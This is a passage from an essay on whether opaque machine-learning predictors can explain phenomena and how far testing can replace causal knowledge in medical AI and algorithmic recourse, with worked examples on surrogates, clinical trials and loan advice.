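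The optimists' and sceptics' views can be reconciled, because scientists can use many runs of a model to help explain a phenomenon even though a single prediction, however accurate, does not explain it. Knüsel and Baumberger trained a model that averages many decision trees to predict the earth's temperature from natural and human influences on the climate. The model reproduced the observed warming only when the human influences were included. Beisbart accepts this as a way to identify a partial cause and so contribute to an explanation.

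However, the method works only if a change in the input isn't a sign of a change in another cause that the model leaves out. In world B, a researcher who used it would wrongly conclude that the protein makes patients worse. Climate scientists had independent reasons to think that greenhouse gases warm the planet. Where nobody knows the causes, researchers can't easily tell whether this condition holds.

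Beisbart also thinks that success alone could make it plausible that a network had picked up the relevant laws or causes, provided it predicted correctly in an extremely broad range of cases. He judges the range of present-day networks too narrow. McCormick (2026) argues in *Position* that when data contain many variables that can stand in for the real causes, incompatible mechanisms generally fit the observations almost equally well across the whole range of the data. A broader range therefore helps only if it includes cases in which the rival mechanisms lead to different results. The theorem of Richens and Everitt, which says that a sufficiently robust agent must have learned an approximate causal model, also requires such cases.

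### The defence from idealisation

Will Fleisher defends simplified explanations by comparing them with idealised models in science. His opponents say that a surrogate model such as LIME's provides only a rationale, because it works quite differently from the network it imitates. Fleisher replies that scientific models often misrepresent what they describe and still provide understanding. Physicists can derive the ideal gas law, for example, by falsely assuming that molecules take up no space and don't attract one another. The law still describes ordinary air to within a fraction of a percent, and the derivation shows why heating a gas raises its pressure. So misrepresenting a network shouldn't automatically disqualify a surrogate model as a source of understanding.

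This is a good reply to the view that only an exact copy of a network's calculations could explain its behaviour. But the surrogate is an idealised model of the network, and understanding the network helps a researcher understand a disease only if the network represents what causes the disease.

The comparison with gases works less well if one extends Fleisher's argument and treats the network itself as an idealised model of the disease. Physicists know which assumptions about gases are false, and they know the errors are usually harmless because at ordinary pressure the molecules fill only a tiny part of the space. They can also predict that the law will fail when a gas is highly compressed. Nobody can do this for a network if the causes are unknown, because deciding which simplifications are harmless requires knowing what matters. For example, a model that leaves out the hidden condition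 in world C predicts perfectly well but omits the only cause.

### The network as the explanation

The boldest position is that a complex network can itself be the explanation of a complex system. Its defender can argue that some systems, such as a cell with thousands of interacting genes, may have no short description, in which case any simplification a person could follow would leave out something important. On this view, if a network reproduces the whole system accurately, there is no further explanation to find.

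Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell had a similar idea in 1996, before modern networks. They suggested that people might one day take "Can you explain it?" to mean "Can you grow it?", that is, "Can you produce it in a simulation?" Beisbart rejects the view that networks introduce a new kind of explanation in this way. He argues that explaining is a special achievement, and that we lose the difference between explaining and describing if everything that reproduces a phenomenon counts as an explanation.

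A more concrete objection is that the best predictor, 0.6x, is the same in all three worlds. If it explained the disease, the same explanation would be correct whether the protein caused the disease or the disease caused the protein.

A more careful version of the bold view would cover only networks that also predict the results of interventions. If a network correctly predicted what happens to a cell after any change to its genes, a biologist could ask it thousands of "what if" questions and use the answers to choose treatments. She would have a lot of causal knowledge, even if no simpler theory of the cell was possible. Beisbart would probably say that she still doesn't have explanatory understanding herself, because she has to ask the computer. At most, she and the computer would understand the cell together. The bold view seems fairly attractive here, since people also rely on notes and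 instruments. But the models that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested are far from predicting interventions this well, since they could not beat simple addition at predicting the effects of changing two genes.

### Insight and discovery

Other philosophers ask less of the model. María Martínez-Ordaz argues that scientists can gain insights into a phenomenon from an opaque analysis of big data, and eventually some understanding, even while they are ignorant of the theoretical structure behind the results. Physicists' work on hydrogen shows how this could happen. Soon after Balmer published his formula, Johannes Rydberg found that it fits a more general pattern:

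1/λ = R (1/n₁² − 1/n₂²)

Balmer's lines are the cases where n₁ = 2. Nobody could yet say why whole numbers mattered, but physicists now knew that each line depends on the difference between two similar terms. Bohr later interpreted the terms as energies, so physicists had learned from the pattern what a theory needed to explain.

Rydberg could see the pattern because he had a short formula. A network that predicted the same wavelengths would contain the pattern in some form, but somebody would have to extract it before anyone could see it. And some patterns never lead to an explanation, which scientists usually discover only after they have tried to find one.

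Duede argues that a network's opacity matters little as long as scientists use the network to find ideas but justify them in some other way. For example, mathematicians working with DeepMind trained a network to predict one property of a knot, its signature, from measurements of the knot's geometry. Feature scores showed that three of the measurements mattered most. The mathematicians turned this into a conjecture and found that it was false. They then proved a corrected version, and anyone can check the proof without trusting or understanding the network.

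Duede's argument is hard to dispute, and Beisbart calls the usefulness of networks for discovery uncontroversial. But the argument doesn't show that a surrogate provides understanding, because the understanding comes from the proof. In medicine it has to come from an experiment instead, and for many diseases nobody can yet carry out the right experiment.

### Where the positions part

Much of the dispute depends on how much a model has to do before it counts as explaining something. Four examples separate the possible requirements:

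| | Predicts what people observe | Predicts what happens if they intervene | Describes a mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pneumonia model's term for asthma | Yes | No | No |
| Charles's law of gases | Yes | Yes | No |
| The theory that gases consist of moving molecules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Schelling's model, before Clark's studies | Not shown | Not shown | Yes, a possible one |

Charles's law, for example, correctly predicts that a balloon's volume will rise by 10% if somebody heats it from 300 to 330 kelvin at constant pressure. The law gives a cause, the heating, but not the mechanism by which heat makes a gas expand. Siegel and Craver, in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, argue that people use "phenomenological law" in several senses, and that even a theory of explanation based on mechanisms counts some of these laws as explanatory. Philosophers who require a mechanism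 might still say that Charles's law explains nothing. So calling a network phenomenological, as Jensen does, doesn't settle whether it explains anything. That also depends on whether its predictions hold when somebody intervenes.

Whether the asthma term provides understanding depends mostly on what "understanding" means. The term provides some objectual understanding, because asthma was associated with a lower death rate in those hospitals, but it doesn't provide explanatory understanding of why asthmatic patients died less often. Sullivan, Räz and Beisbart could all accept both claims.

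They would still disagree about whether scientists can lower link uncertainty without learning how the model works, which is partly an empirical question. Researchers lowered it for the antibiotic enterololin without interpreting DiffDock, but those studying Alzheimer's disease had to look inside their network before they thought of testing the lengths of DNA fragments. Sullivan's view therefore fits models whose predictions are themselves hypotheses about a mechanism. Räz and Beisbart's view fits the more common models that predict only an outcome, because researchers who don't know what such a model relies on may have no hypothesis to test.

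## Acting on predictions without a causal account

Doctors have to treat patients whether or not anyone understands their disease. How much they need to know about its causes depends on what they use a prediction for.

Suppose a model accurately predicts how severe a disease will be from the level of a protein in the blood, but nobody knows why the two are related. A hospital can still use the model to decide how many intensive care beds to keep free. Keeping a bed free does not change how ill anyone becomes, so all the hospital needs from the model is P(Y | X = x), the probability of severe disease in patients with protein level x. The hospital also has to know that intensive care helps, but it can learn that without knowing what causes the disease.

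A drug company that hopes to treat the disease by lowering the protein needs P(Y | do(X = x)) instead, which the model does not provide. A hospital in another country needs to know whether P(Y | X = x) is the same for its patients. If people there eat differently, the answer may depend on whether the protein causes the disease or is only correlated with it.

### London's argument from medicine

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers on whether doctors need explanations from medical AI and found no consensus. It identifies the philosopher Alex John London as the leading figure among those who value accuracy more than explanations.

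London (2019) notes that people expect experts to justify their decisions as a structural engineer can justify the design of a bridge, by calculating the loads on it. London thinks this standard suits engineering because engineers understand the relevant causes fairly completely. In medicine, the causes of a disease are often uncertain, and doctors regularly prescribe drugs without knowing how they work. Lithium, for example, has stabilised patients' moods for decades, and researchers still disagree about why.

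Doctors' own judgement can be just as opaque. A patient may be older than the people in a drug's trial, or have other illnesses, so her doctor has to judge from experience whether the drug will suit her. The doctor may not be able to explain that judgement, and an equally qualified colleague might disagree.

London also argues that acting on plausible theories has harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. Another mistaken theory led doctors to give women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although there is usually a theory of why each should work.

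London concludes that careful testing is a better guide than explanation when knowledge of causes is incomplete. If doctors choose a less accurate model because they can understand it, they will miss diagnoses that the more accurate one would have caught. He would let hospitals use a model only for tasks on which it has been validated. He also wants trials that compare its effect on patients' health with that of current practice, and further checks once it is in use.

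Most of his examples hold up. He says that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, but the gap was about 72 years. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and in 1971 John Vane showed that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. Nitroglycerin fits the description better. William Murrell reported in 1879 that it relieves angina, a chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart, and Ferid Murad found 98 years later, in 1977, that it releases nitric oxide, which relaxes blood vessels.

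London's remarks on Alzheimer's disease are less convincing now. He cites the repeated failure of drugs aimed at amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, as a possible sign that the theory behind the drugs was false. In a large trial reported in 2022, an antibody that removes amyloid modestly slowed patients' decline, so the theory may be at least partly right.

London's most instructive example is a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in people at high risk of lung cancer. Researchers stopped it early because the people taking the supplements had more lung cancer and more deaths. London uses the trial to show that expectations about vitamins can be wrong. But researchers had expected a benefit partly because people who ate more beta-carotene got less lung cancer. Although that association was a reasonable basis for forecasting who would get cancer, it was a bad basis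 for deciding whether to give people supplements. The trial therefore counts as much against acting on correlations as against acting on theories.

The drug examples also support only acting without a known mechanism, since the doctors still have causal knowledge. When a trial shows that lithium stabilises mood, they learn what happens if they give it. An accurate predictor trained on ordinary records provides neither the effect of a treatment nor its mechanism. London accepts this. He says that the model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk was correct about their risk under standard care, and that how to improve patients' outcomes is a separate causal question.

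He suggests that such a model could still help find patients who might benefit from extra care. That is a sensible starting point, but treatment doesn't always help the highest-risk patients most. Suppose a treatment lowers the risk of death from 50% to 48% in one group and from 20% to 10% in another. A hospital that can treat 100 people would save two lives by choosing the high-risk group and ten by choosing the other. To choose well, the hospital needs to know how much the treatment helps each group. A trial can estimate this even if nobody understands what causes the disease.

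### A record of reliable results

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, offer a more general defence of relying on opaque processes. Their view, computational reliabilism, is a version of the idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. They developed it for computer simulations, which are often "epistemically opaque". Paul Humphreys, quoted by Schmidt and Blatt, defines a process as opaque to a person if she does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning everything about it that bears on whether its results are justified. Durán and Formanek argue that people may trust the results if the process is reliable, even if nobody can check every step.

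They name four sources of evidence for reliability: checking the program and its results, testing whether the results survive changes in the assumptions, the history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Durán later extended the theory from simulations to algorithms more broadly. He contrasts it with the view that justification comes from showing how an algorithm computes its outputs.

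The theory fits weather simulations better than it fits a network that predicts an unexplained disease. For the disease there are no well-established equations to check, so trust in the network depends much more on its track record.

A model's test record can be strong evidence of how well it will predict, but only for cases like those it was tested on. If a model makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen patients, we can be about 95% confident that its error rate in that population is below 1%. This calculation does not cover patients at a hospital with different equipment, or patients whose protein level a doctor has changed.

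Acting on predictions can also change the record used to judge the model. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients will deteriorate overnight without treatment, and a model flags 80 of them along with 90 who will stay well. About 47% of its flags are correct. If nurses treat everyone it flags and prevent a quarter of the 80 cases, only 60 of the 170 flagged patients deteriorate, and about 35% of the flags appear correct. Someone who looked only at the record might retire the model for inaccuracy, even though the drop came from successful treatment that the model had prompted.

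### Drug trials and accuracy tests

London compares opaque models with drugs that work for unknown reasons, but people usually test the two differently. A drug trial assigns patients at random to receive the drug or not, and estimates

E[Y | do(drug)] − E[Y | do(no drug)]

where Y measures the patient's health. An accuracy test compares predictions with outcomes and changes nothing. In the overnight example, the model would get the same score on such a test if early treatment prevented 20 cases of deterioration or none at all.

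Researchers can test a model by choosing at random which wards use it. Such a trial estimates the effect of using the model, including how doctors and nurses respond to it. A critic of London quoted by Blackman and Veerapen points out that people respond to an algorithm's output differently from their own judgement or a colleague's advice, so greater accuracy may not lead to better health. London's proposal for trials that measure patients' health would meet this objection, but current practice often falls short of it. Mangalam and Kiyono (2026), in *Stop comparing spells*, cite analyses which found that the FDA, the American regulator, had cleared many medical devices on the basis of past data from a single site.

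The results of even a proper trial of a model may not hold elsewhere. Another critic in the review argues that the effects of drugs often carry over from trials to ordinary practice, whereas a model can fail at another hospital in the same city. During its development, one network detected diabetic eye disease better than specialists did, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand made many photographs unusable. Scientific models have failed similarly when researchers tested them on conditions missing from their training data.

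Blackman and Veerapen reply that this is a problem with the quality of a model and its training data, and that an explanation would not guarantee success at a new hospital. They think a doctor can compare her patient with the people in the training data, as she would with the people in a drug trial. That comparison can help with recorded differences, such as age, but it would not have helped with the lighting, because a list of the patients' ages and sexes doesn't describe the room. An explanation of the network probably wouldn't have helped either, but a trial run at the new hospital would have.

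Drugs and models differ partly in degree, since drugs also work better in some populations than in others. But doctors have reason to expect a drug to work in another country because it acts on molecules that people everywhere share. A network's prediction also depends on the camera, the lighting and the way a hospital keeps its records. A hospital that doesn't know which of these matter has to test the model locally, and again when something changes.

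### When a prediction looks wrong

Mangalam and Kiyono argue that without mechanistic reasoning, methods "work until they fail" and nobody can work out why. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has a 73% chance of developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, within six hours. The patient has normal vital signs and no obvious infection. The model may have detected an early warning that the doctor can't see, or the patient may merely be taking the same medicines as people who had sepsis in the training data. The doctor doesn't know which, so Mangalam and Kiyono say she must either obey the model or ignore it.

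If the hospital has kept records, she can also look up how often patients who seemed well but received a high score went on to develop sepsis. If 40 out of 100 did, she has good reason to watch this patient closely, even without knowing what the model detected. The records are less useful for repairing the model. If the figure drops to 5 out of 100 next year, she will know that something has gone wrong but not whether the cause is a new laboratory machine, a different mix of patients or a change in the disease.

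Being able to read a model can help with repairs, as another of Mangalam and Kiyono's examples illustrates. The QT interval is a stretch of the heartbeat that doctors measure to judge the risk of a dangerous rhythm. It gets shorter as the heart beats faster, so they correct it for RR, the time between beats in seconds. Two common formulas are

Bazett: QTc = QT / √RR
Fridericia: QTc = QT / ∛RR

For a QT interval of 360 milliseconds and a heart rate of 100 beats a minute, the RR interval is 0.6 seconds. Bazett's formula gives 465 milliseconds and Fridericia's gives 427, so a doctor who treats anything over 450 as prolonged would reach opposite conclusions from the two formulas. The formulas are simple enough for researchers to see that the square root makes Bazett's correction larger at high heart rates, but they needed measurements from patients to learn that it is too large.

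Mangalam and Kiyono separate three properties of a model: whether people can read it, whether it captures a real biological mechanism, and whether people can test its behaviour by changing its inputs. They describe these as independent, but later say that people must be able to read a model before they can judge its mechanism or test it. That seems too strong, since they accept that researchers can probe an opaque sepsis model, for instance by lowering a patient's lactate reading to see whether the score falls. Such a test might show that the score depends on something irrelevant, but not whether lowering lactate in the patient's blood would prevent sepsis.

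Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, make a more modest case for explanations. Post hoc explanations, such as LIME's, approximate a model's behaviour after training. Critics call them rationalisations, and some experimental evidence supports the critics. Explanations sometimes led people to rely too much on a model, and in one study explanations that conveyed no information produced about as much trust as real ones.

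Hatherley and colleagues reply that an approximation can still be useful. In a study by Julian Senoner and colleagues, radiologists looked for lung lesions in X-rays with help from a model. When they also saw maps of the areas that had most influenced the model, they were 4.7 percentage points more accurate and more likely to follow its correct predictions and overrule its mistakes. But the radiologists already knew what lesions look like. For a disease that nobody understands, they would have less to compare the maps with.

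### Advice that changes only the prediction

Algorithmic recourse is advice on what a person should change to get a different decision from a model, such as approval for a loan that a bank has refused. It uses a prediction to guide action, so mistakes about causes matter immediately.

In an example from König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, a hospital uses a model to turn away visitors who probably have Covid. Half of all visitors have had a vaccination. In this invented world, 9% of vaccinated and 91% of unvaccinated visitors are infected. Symptoms appear in 95% of infected visitors and 5% of the others. The model predicts whether a visitor is free of Covid from vaccination and symptoms:

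log-odds of being free of Covid = −4.3 + 3.7 × vaccinated + 5.1 × no symptoms

The hospital admits anyone whose predicted probability of being free of Covid is at least 50%, which means everyone without symptoms. Suppose an unvaccinated visitor has a cough, and her predicted probability is about 1%. If she takes cough drops and the symptoms disappear, it rises to 69% and the hospital lets her in. The cough drops have not changed her actual chance of being free of Covid, which was about 0.5%.

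| Among 500 visitors whom the model turns away | Before cough drops | After cough drops |
|---|---|---|
| Infected | 475 | 475 |
| Admitted | 0 | 500 |
| Share the model classifies correctly | 95% | 5% |

The explanation "the model turned you away because of your symptoms" is correct, and removing the symptoms will get the visitor admitted. Taking cough drops is still bad advice because they suppress an effect of the infection without treating it. If the hospital retrains its model on visitors who have followed the advice, the new model also requires vaccination, so the cough drops get only about 13% of the people who took them admitted, those who were already vaccinated.

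### Why nobody can guarantee the advice

Even if someone cares only about the decision, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that an adviser usually can't guarantee success without knowing the structural equations. This is because changing one feature of a person can change others, and the adviser has to predict those changes for that particular person.

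A simplified version of their proof goes as follows. A bank lends to anyone who scores at least 6 for savings on a scale from 1 to 10. An applicant who scores 1 asks whether a training course would help. Everyone has a hidden trait U, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. Here are two possible worlds:

Constant world: savings = U, with or without the course
Reversing world: savings = U without the course, and 11 − U with it

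In both worlds, half of the people who take the course score at least 6, and so do half of those who don't. A randomised trial of any size would give the same results in either world. The applicant scores 1 without the course, so her U is 1. The course would leave her at 1 in the constant world but raise her to 10 in the reversing world.

Finding out which world she lives in would require observing the same person with and without the course, all else being equal. Measuring people before and after the course comes close only if we assume that U doesn't change in the meantime. Advice to one person depends on a counterfactual, which is on the top rung of Pearl's ladder, and a trial supplies information only for the rung below.

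The proof rules out a general guarantee, but some advice is still safe. If the recommended change affects none of the person's other features, the adviser can calculate the new prediction. If everyone who took the course in a trial scored at least 6, the applicant could expect to do so too. Giving safe advice is difficult when the action helps some people and not others.

### Advice that probably works

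Karimi and colleagues therefore look for the cheapest action with a high probability of changing the prediction. They propose two methods.

In one, they assume that each feature equals some unknown function of its causes plus normally distributed noise. Many functions fit the data, so they average over them, which gives a range of possible results for this person. If h is the model's output after the action, they require

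average of h ≥ 0.5 + γ × standard deviation of h

where γ sets how cautious the advice is. With γ = 2 and a standard deviation of 0.05, for example, the average has to reach 0.6 instead of just 0.5.

The other method makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates the average effect of the action on people who share the features that the action can't affect, such as age. The advice therefore suits a group of similar people instead of one individual.

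Karimi and colleagues tested both methods on simulated loan applications, where they knew the true equations. With a simple linear model making the decisions, they got these results:

| Basis for the advice | Advice that changed the prediction | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| The true equations | 100% | 15.8 |
| One fitted set of linear equations | 19% | 15.4 |
| An average over many possible equations | 100% | 18.0 |
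| The average effect on similar people | 94% | 23.7 |

The size of the recommended change is given as a percentage of each feature's range. The single set of equations probably did so badly because the smallest change that works takes a person only just past the threshold, where a small error leaves her short. The gap was much smaller with another type of decision model, where the same method succeeded 94% of the time.

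Both methods need a correct causal diagram and no hidden confounders, so they can handle uncertainty about how strongly one feature affects another, but not about which features affect which. They also measure success by the bank's prediction rather than by actual repayment.

König and colleagues add the outcome to the causal model and recommend only actions on its causes. In their simulation of hiring programmers, the usual methods advised applicants to add activity to their profiles on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Almost none of those who did so became better qualified. The new method advised getting a degree or more experience, which worked for at least 93% of applicants but took much more effort. If the advice has a probability γ of improving the outcome, and the decision model stays accurate after people follow it, the probability of acceptance is at least

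(γ − t) / (1 − t)

where t is the threshold for acceptance. A 95% chance of improvement and a threshold of 50% therefore give at least a 90% chance of acceptance.

Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, find that most recourse methods still aim only to change the prediction. For instance, borrowers might open dummy credit card accounts to raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. The lender then has to retrain its model, and the old advice stops working. Avasarala and colleagues prove that repeated retraining stabilizes if borrowers respond weakly enough to the advice. In their experiments, accounting for causes reduced the incentive to manipulate scores, but this requires the lender to know how each feature affects the other features and repayment.

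### What each use requires

How far testing can make up for missing causal knowledge depends on the use:

| Use | What a surrogate can support | What needs causal knowledge | What testing can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting an outcome in familiar conditions | Finding obvious faults, such as reliance on a label in the image | Little, if acting on the forecast doesn't affect the outcome | Accuracy tests on new cases, repeated over time |
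| Deciding who should get a proven treatment | Listing the features that raise the predicted risk | Which patients benefit most | Trials that estimate the benefit in each group |
| Choosing something new to change | Suggesting candidates | Whether changing it affects the outcome | An experiment on that change, even if the mechanism stays unknown |
| Using a model at a new hospital | Showing which inputs to compare between hospitals | Which differences matter | A local test before use and monitoring afterwards |
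| Repairing a model that has failed | Showing which inputs now affect the output differently | Whether the phenomenon itself has changed | Trying repairs and testing each one, which can be slow |
| Telling a person how to change a decision | Identifying changes to the inputs that would alter the prediction | How changing one feature affects her others | Trials on similar people, which give a probability instead of a guarantee |
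| Telling a person how to change the outcome | Suggesting actions to investigate | Which features cause the outcome, and how they affect her | Trials that measure the outcome itself, with the same limit for individuals |
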